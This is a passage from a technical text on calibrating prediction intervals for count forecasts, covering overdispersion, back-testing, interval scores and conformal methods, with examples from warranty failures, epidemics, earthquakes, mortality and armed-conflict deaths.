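Menssen, Dammann and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data and their application*, estimated overdispersion in data from the Ames test, which screens chemicals for mutations by counting bacterial colonies. The data came from 49 laboratory settings with at least five untreated control groups each. Most settings showed more variation than a Poisson model allows, and in the most extreme case the variance was 8.7 times the Poisson variance.

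They then simulated 5,000 data sets for each of 36 conditions, with 5 to 100 past groups and up to five times the Poisson variance. Nominal 95% limits that ignored the extra variation had coverage as low as 58%. Uncalibrated intervals that allowed for it still fell short of 95% with fewer than 20 past groups. Calibrated intervals came close to 95% even with five past groups.

Insurers face a similar problem when they predict how many claims will still arrive for accidents that have already happened. The usual method, the chain ladder, projects each year's claims from the reporting pattern of earlier years. *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder* (2026) reports the coverage of nominal 95% intervals in simulations with overdispersed claim counts.

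| Treatment of the extra variation | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Poisson model, which ignores it | 13% to 55% |
| Overdispersed Poisson model with a bootstrap of the residuals | 82% to 88% |
| Negative binomial model | 89% to 95% |

The first two methods give identical point forecasts, so a forecaster who checked only the predicted totals would see no difference between them. The third has an advantage in this comparison because the simulated claims came from a negative binomial distribution, and real claims might follow neither model.

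Correct intervals for the parts of a group do not guarantee a correct interval for the total. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) forecasts weekly infectious disease counts by prefecture. For syphilis, the predicted chance of a week without cases closely matched the observed frequency in the prefectures. The national intervals were computed by adding up the prefectures as if the variation left unexplained by the model were independent between them. The nominal 95% intervals for one week ahead contained the national count in 83% of weeks for syphilis, 81% for legionellosis, 86% for infections with a dangerous group of E. coli bacteria, and 92% for amoebic infections.

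Multiplying the variance of the national forecast by a factor estimated from earlier forecast weeks raised coverage to between 92% and 96%. This adjustment uses past forecast errors, which include the effects of whatever the model left out. It suits a weekly forecast with years of past outcomes, but Product A's forecaster has no earlier outcomes of the same kind.

### Responses to an uncertain model

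The most direct response is to repeat the forecast with other models, as Hong and colleagues did for the power transformers. In the leukaemia trial, the 13 models' lower limits for the final date ranged from 33 to 75, and their upper limits from 73 to 121. That range is a useful warning, but it has no coverage rate because it depends on which models the forecaster tried. The forecaster can also simulate data from one plausible family, fit another and measure the coverage. Unlike ordinary calibration, this test includes the error from using the wrong family, but only for the alternatives the forecaster thinks of.

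Knowing what causes the events can narrow the choice of distribution, and Tian and colleagues recommend consulting experts on the physics or chemistry of the failure. A lognormal distribution suits a lifetime that results from multiplying many small, independent random effects, as in crack growth under repeated stress or corrosion in microelectronics. A Weibull distribution suits a system that fails when the first of many similar parts fails. For example, if each link of a chain has a lognormal lifetime, the lifetime of the whole chain is closer to a Weibull. The Fréchet distribution arises when the maximum of many random quantities drives the failure.

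This reasoning narrows the choice of family but does not settle it. Real products can have several causes of failure, and the argument about minimums holds only approximately for a finite number of parts. Still, the reasoning draws on evidence from outside the observed period, which a test of fit cannot do.

When the cause is unknown, forecasters often choose the Weibull because it predicts more failures than the lognormal or Fréchet, and Tian and colleagues call this the conservative choice. It makes the count less likely to exceed the upper bound but more likely to fall below the lower one. For a depot that stocks spare parts, an overestimate usually does less harm than a shortage. In a clinical trial, an overestimate can be the worse error. A planner who expected 75 to 121 more events in the leukaemia trial would have counted on more statistical information than the trial produced. In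 that trial, the Weibull predicted more events than the lognormal, as Tian and colleagues describe, and it also had the largest error.

More detailed data can reduce the need to extrapolate. If failures depend on use and some owners use a product much more than others, the forecaster can model lifetime in miles or hours of operation. The heaviest users reach high totals early, so their failures show what to expect from other owners later. The forecaster must still predict each owner's future use, but that is often easier than guessing the upper part of a lifetime curve.

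Covariates, which are measured characteristics of the units or their surroundings, help when conditions differ. For the Firestone tires, a model that included temperature could have given separate failure rates for hot and cool countries. A model of seasonal warranty claims can include the time of year. Covariates help only if the relevant condition varies in the data. With records from only part of one year, a forecaster cannot estimate a seasonal pattern and has to borrow it from an earlier, similar product.

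## Checking intervals against outcomes that have occurred

Real outcomes reflect errors that a simulation omits because the tester didn't think of them. A forecaster can use past outcomes instead of waiting years for new ones. In this procedure, called back-testing, the forecaster goes back to a past date, computes the interval that the method would have given then, and checks whether the later count fell inside it. Repeating this from many past dates gives an estimate of coverage under real conditions.

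### Forecasting from a past date

A back-test for Product A could start from month 36.

1. Remove every failure after month 36 and treat those units as still working at 36 months.
2. Fit the Weibull distribution to the remaining data, which would contain about 52 failures according to the curve fitted earlier.
3. Use the method under test to compute an interval for the number of failures in the next 12 months.
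4. Check whether the recorded number of failures in those 12 months lies inside the interval.

This test is slightly harder than the real forecast because the data at month 36 contain fewer failures. The ratio v₁ of estimation variance to chance variance is about 1.4 instead of 0.96, and the limiting coverage of an uncalibrated 90% interval is about 71% instead of 76%.

Some back-checks move the forecast date but keep parameters estimated from all the data, as Hong and colleagues had to do for the power transformers. This weakens the test. In the constant-rate example, let X be the past count and Y the future count, in windows of equal length. A back-check that fits the rate to both windows predicts that Y will be (X + Y)/2. The error, (Y − X)/2, has half the chance variance, while the error of a genuine forecast has twice the chance variance. The uncalibrated 95% interval therefore appears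 to have about 99% coverage, but its real coverage is about 83%.

Refitting on all the data is one form of leakage, which occurs when information from after the forecast date enters the forecast. Using revised data is another. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* (Amaral, Wolffram and colleagues, 2025) explains that disease surveillance counts are subject to reporting delays and later corrections, so today's figure for a past week may differ from the one forecasters had at the time. The US CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health Video 5* (2026) illustrates this with influenza forecasts for Nevada, showing the hospital admissions data available when modelers made the forecast in March 2025 and the admissions that hospitals eventually reported. A fair back-test fits the model to the data available at the time and scores the forecast against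 the counts eventually reported. A manufacturer can do the same if its warranty records give both the date of each failure and the date it was reported.

Choosing a model can also leak test outcomes into the forecast, as when a forecaster picks a lifetime distribution because it did best over the whole record. Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, guarded against this by testing models of weekly earthquake counts in the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains in two stages. The first stage compared models on data up to 2023, partly by refitting them for each test year to earlier years only. The second used earthquakes from 2024 to September 2026, which Alim downloaded after freezing the analysis. One linear model matched the number of busy weeks well in the first stage, but in the second its forecasts drifted far from the outcomes and it failed the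 test. Three predictions that Alim had recorded beforehand also turned out wrong.

Earthquake researchers call a back-test of this kind pseudoprospective. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) describes one with monthly forecasts, in which each month's parameters come only from earlier earthquakes. A prospective test is stricter, because the forecaster publishes the interval before the outcome exists and nobody can adjust the method afterwards. The US Geological Survey publishes its aftershock forecasts online, and *A Three-Year Update on the Performance of the USGS Aftershock Forecasts* notes that this allows a prospective evaluation for a long sequence in Puerto Rico. *Aftershock Forecasts Following the M6.4 and M7.1 Ridgecrest, California Earthquakes* reports that, for the 2019 sequence, the agency counted a forecast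 as successful if its 95% range contained the observed number of aftershocks.

### How little a few forecasts prove

Suppose a forecaster back-tests a method on 20 independent forecasts with 95% intervals. If the true coverage is exactly 95%, the chance of no misses is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the chance of two or more misses is about 26%. The table compares this method with one whose true coverage is 83%, like the uncalibrated interval in the constant-rate example.

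| Misses in 20 forecasts | True coverage 95% | True coverage 83% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 2% |
| 1 | 38% | 10% |
| 2 or 3 | 25% | 43% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 45% |

A forecaster who rejects any method with two or more misses will reject a sound method about a quarter of the time. Requiring four or more misses makes that error rare, but the method with 83% coverage then passes more often than not. Distinguishing 90% coverage from 95% takes about 185 independent forecasts for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the lower coverage.

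A single back-test of Product A provides even less evidence of calibration. The outcome would fall inside the calibrated 90% interval about 90% of the time and inside the uncalibrated one about 71% of the time, so a pass is only about 1.3 times as likely with the calibrated interval.

A cumulative forecast with eight target dates gives eight hits or misses, but these are not independent tests, because the dates share events and estimation error. In the leukaemia trial, the Weibull interval missed only at the last three dates, and those misses were nearly a single miss. If the misses at any two of the eight dates have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for clustered failures gives the number of misses 4.5 times the variance it would have if the outcomes were independent, so the eight dates provide less information than two independent forecasts. It is safer to count one outcome for each forecast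 date and to choose forecast dates far enough apart that the windows do not overlap.

Outcomes in different places can also depend on one another, because an influenza season or a hot summer affects many regions at once. To allow for this, Alim resampled the earthquake data in blocks of five weeks and kept all 17 map cells of a week together. Only six of the 2,448 combinations of cell and week in the first test period had three or more earthquakes, and the resampling gave a 95% range of about 2 to 12 for that number. Six were enough to reject a standard aftershock model with Poisson counts, which predicted 0.72, but too few to distinguish between three models that allow for clustering, which predicted between 4.5 and 5.5.

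### The interval score

A forecaster can easily achieve 95% coverage with useless intervals. For Product A, they could issue an interval from 0 to 9,920 in 19 forecasts out of 20 and from 0 to 0 in the other, and coverage would be about 95%.

The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery proposed in 2007, penalizes both misses and needless width. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α and an outcome y, it is

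S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest limit, if y is outside).

Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each event by which the count misses the interval adds as much to the score as 20 events of width. The table gives the scores of the two intervals for Product A, which are 19 and 26 events wide, for three possible outcomes.

| Failures in the next 12 months | Uncalibrated, 23–42 | Calibrated, 20–46 |
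|---|---|---|
| 38 | 19 | 26 |
| 45 | 79 | 26 |
| 50 | 179 | 106 |

Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters get the best average score by reporting the limits they believe. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper limit by a small amount d. The width grows by d, and whenever the outcome lies above the limit, the penalty falls by 2d/α. If the chance of an outcome above the limit is p, the average score changes by d(1 − 2p/α). Raising the limit improves the score while p is greater than α/2 and worsens it once p is smaller, so the best upper limit leaves a probability of α/2 above it. The same argument applies to the lower limit.

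The effect of ignoring estimation error is easiest to calculate when the future count is approximately normal. If the chance standard deviation is 1 and the estimation variance equals the chance variance, the forecast error has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414.

- The uncalibrated 90% interval extends 1.645 either side of the forecast. Its width is 3.29 and its average penalty for misses is 3.42, for a score of about 6.7.
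- The calibrated interval extends 1.645 × 1.414, or 2.33, either side. Its width is 4.65 and its average penalty is 1.18, for a score of about 5.8.

Excess width also worsens the score. If the forecaster issued a 99% interval in place of the calibrated 90% one, the outcome would almost never fall outside it, but the average score would be about 7.4, worse than that of the uncalibrated interval.

| v₁ | Coverage of uncalibrated 90% interval | Uncalibrated score | Calibrated score |
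|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 76% | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 54% | 15.3 | 9.2 |

Calibration improves the average score by less than 2% when estimation variance is a quarter of chance variance, and by about 40% when it is four times chance variance. This improvement comes from avoiding a few large penalties for outcomes far outside the uncalibrated interval. When v₁ is 1, the calibrated interval scores better in only about 23% of forecasts, because in the rest the outcome falls inside the uncalibrated interval or barely outside it. A forecaster with a short record could therefore easily conclude that the narrower, uncalibrated interval is better.

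Epidemic forecasters usually report a weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of disease forecasts from wastewater data, calls the de facto standard in the field. The score averages the interval scores at several nominal levels, each multiplied by α/2, and is the sum of penalties for width, outcomes above the upper limit and outcomes below the lower limit.

*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) compares 30-day forecasts from ten models and shows that intervals with higher coverage can score much worse. Coverage of the nominal 95% intervals ranged from 12% to 88%. An exponential growth model had the highest coverage, but its intervals were 1.39 million wide on average and its weighted interval score was about 72,500 (lower is better). The Holt model, which extends the recent trend, had only 78% coverage, but its intervals were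 about 169,000 wide and scored about 32,200. The Holt intervals still need correction, but they are the better starting point. Both coverage figures are imprecise because the six test windows started only about ten days apart and overlap heavily.

### Limits from past errors

A back-test produces a record of forecast errors. The national infectious disease forecasts used such errors to rescale a model's variance, but a forecaster can also use them to set the limits of the next interval directly.

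Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval by ranking past forecast errors. Suppose a forecaster knows the sizes of 19 past errors and makes a new forecast. If the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, it will be the largest with probability 1/20. An interval that extends as far from the forecast as the largest past error therefore has at least 95% coverage. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (Randahl, Williams and Hegre, 2024) gives the general condition that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee then holds for any forecasting model and any number of past errors.

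With fewer than 19 past errors, the only 95% interval with this guarantee is infinitely wide. Finite intervals at higher levels require more past errors. In the tests reported in *Extreme conformal prediction*, the ordinary method gave infinitely wide intervals at the two highest levels, the higher being 99.99%.

Errors also have to come from comparable forecasts, because the error from a three-month forecast is a poor guide to the error in a twelve-month one. A manufacturer with no earlier forecasts for a product could pool the errors from dozens of similar products, each measured relative to its forecast.

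#### Weekly deaths in 23 countries

Duerst and Schöley (2024), in *Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths*, compared intervals based on past forecast errors with model-based ones. They divided about 22 years of weekly deaths in each of 23 European countries into eight overlapping series, each with five years of data for fitting followed by two years to forecast. They used the forecast errors from the first five series to set the widths of the intervals and tested the intervals on the next two series. The last series covered the COVID-19 pandemic. They needed separate series for testing because intervals look good on the errors used to set their widths.

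Duerst and Schöley measured each error as the logarithm of observed deaths divided by predicted deaths. One kind of interval used a smooth, skewed distribution fitted to these errors, with a spread that changed over the year, and another used the raw quantiles of the errors. The model-based intervals came from a negative binomial model whose relative spread was the same in every season. The table shows the coverage of the nominal 95% intervals in the test series.

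| Interval | All weeks | Dec–Feb | Mar–May | Jun–Aug | Sep–Nov | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial | 93% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 99% | 0.365 |
| Past errors, smooth distribution | 91% | 89% | 89% | 91% | 94% | 0.346 |
| Past errors, raw quantiles | 86% | 86% | 82% | 86% | 91% | 0.398 |

Duerst and Schöley call the figures in the first column annual coverage, meaning coverage pooled over the weeks of the year, not coverage of yearly totals. On this measure the negative binomial intervals came closest to 95%, but only because two errors offset each other. The intervals were too wide in autumn and too narrow in winter, when influenza makes deaths hard to predict. The smooth distribution of past errors had the better interval score because its intervals were wider where the errors were larger. Duerst and Schöley calculated the scores on a log scale so that large countries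 would not dominate the average. They suspect that the raw quantiles did badly by overfitting the calibration data.

The smooth distribution scores only about 5% better, and the test series cover about four winters, though they contain thousands of weekly counts. Still, the choice of interval affects conclusions. With the negative binomial intervals, deaths 8% to 12% above the forecast would look unusual in most countries at any time of year, but the threshold rises to as much as 16% in some seasons, and higher in small populations, with the intervals from past errors. Without a pandemic, deaths in a winter week in France have up to a 20% chance of exceeding the forecast by 10% or more.

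The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Duerst and Schöley defend this as the simpler assumption and argue, quoting earlier demographers, that anyone who expects the errors to change should explain why. Forecasters sometimes have such a reason, for instance when a factory changes a part or a health agency changes its reporting rules.

#### Totals over two years

Prediction intervals with close to 95% coverage for single weeks can have much lower coverage for cumulative counts. Cortes, Diaz and colleagues (2026) back-tested nominal 95% intervals for excess deaths over 24 months and found coverage as low as 30% with the World Health Organization's method.

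An invented example shows how weekly and cumulative coverage can differ so much. Suppose a country expects 1,000 deaths a week, with a standard deviation of 50 from weekly variation, and the forecast level itself is typically off by 2.5%, or 25 deaths a week. An interval that ignores the error in the level has about 92% coverage for a single week. Over 104 weeks, the independent weekly variation adds up to a standard deviation of about 510, but the error in the level adds up to 2,600 because it has the same sign every week. The interval for the total has about 29% coverage.

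Cortes and colleagues correct such intervals using prediction errors from historical validation periods, which brings coverage close to the nominal level on average across places and periods. They apply the correction to the gap between excess deaths and reported COVID-19 deaths. The gap was significantly positive in 41 of 51 US jurisdictions and 13 of 30 European countries with the original intervals, and in 22 jurisdictions and 6 countries with the corrected ones.

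#### Deaths in armed conflict

Prediction intervals can have good average coverage over many places but poor coverage in the places that matter most. Randahl and colleagues forecast monthly deaths from armed conflict by country, and about 87% of the country-months had no deaths. The table shows the coverage of nominal 90% intervals in their tests.

| Method | All months | Months without deaths | Months with deaths |
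|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 90% | 99% | 32% |
| Negative binomial | 92% | 99% | 44% |
| Standard conformal | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Bin-conditional conformal, two bins | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The bin-conditional method, which Randahl and colleagues introduced, groups past errors into bins by the size of the outcome. To decide whether a count of 30 belongs in the interval, it compares the error that 30 would imply only with errors from past months that had deaths. For a count of 0, it uses the errors from months without deaths. The resulting intervals are wider and can have gaps, so an interval might include 0 and 8 to 60 but not 1 to 7.

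A sound method can still have low coverage in months with deaths. If a peaceful country has a 5% chance of any deaths next month, an interval from 0 to 0 has 95% coverage, yet it misses every time deaths occur. The bin-conditional method is for users who would accept more false alarms in return for fewer such misses.

Randahl and colleagues assigned country-months to the fitting, calibration and test sets at random, so the model could learn from months after the ones it was tested on. They acknowledge that exchangeability is a strong assumption for conflicts. When they split the data by date instead, the coverage of the bin-conditional intervals stayed close to nominal but fell slightly short for the largest counts.

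### When conditions change

Epidemic forecast errors from a quiet month are a poor guide to errors in the next surge. FluSight, a US program, combines weekly influenza forecasts from research teams into one forecast, called an ensemble. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, coverage of the ensemble's 95% intervals for hospital admissions fell from 90% one week ahead to 84% four weeks ahead in the first season, and from 86% to 78% in the second. Coverage also fell when admissions were changing quickly.

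Other systems do better on average. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports that coverage of nominal 90% intervals was often close to 90%, but dropped in mid-November, when influenza admissions rose earlier than expected. Intervals can also be too wide. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports coverage between 97.7% and 99.6% for 95% intervals 28 days ahead, and the excess width worsens the forecasts' scores.

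A forecaster can keep correcting the width as outcomes arrive. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes a simple rule called quantile tracking. Let q be the distance from the forecast to each limit. After each outcome, the forecaster replaces q with

q + η(m − α),

where m is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and η sets the size of the steps. For a 95% interval, a miss adds 0.95η and a hit subtracts 0.05η, so 19 hits undo one miss. Adding up the steps over T forecasts shows that the miss rate differs from α by exactly the total change in q divided by ηT. If q stays within fixed bounds, the difference shrinks towards zero as T grows, even if the errors are not exchangeable. The guarantee covers only the long run, and the intervals can still be too narrow at the start of every surge and too wide after it.

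The rule also needs quick feedback. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) applies an extended version to forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, where each outcome arrives four weeks after the forecast. For a yearly forecast like Product A's, correct 95% intervals would miss only once in 20 years on average.

An adjustment's benefit depends on how bad the original intervals were. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) tested intervals for the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. On simulated influenza data, the simple 95% intervals had only 51% coverage. Across six nominal levels, the simple intervals' coverage was off by an average of 42 percentage points, which a conformal adjustment reduced to 4. On real influenza data, where coverage was measured against end-of-season estimates, the adjustment reduced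 the average error from 27 points to 4.

*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) reports that a neural network's 90% intervals for British electricity prices in 2025 already had 89.5% coverage before adjustment. A continually updated conformal adjustment raised coverage to 90.0% but widened the intervals by about 5%, and the extra width outweighed the gain in coverage. In the 52 hours when prices rose above £200 per megawatt-hour, the adjustment raised coverage only from 11.5% to 19.2%, because past errors did not indicate when a price spike was likely.
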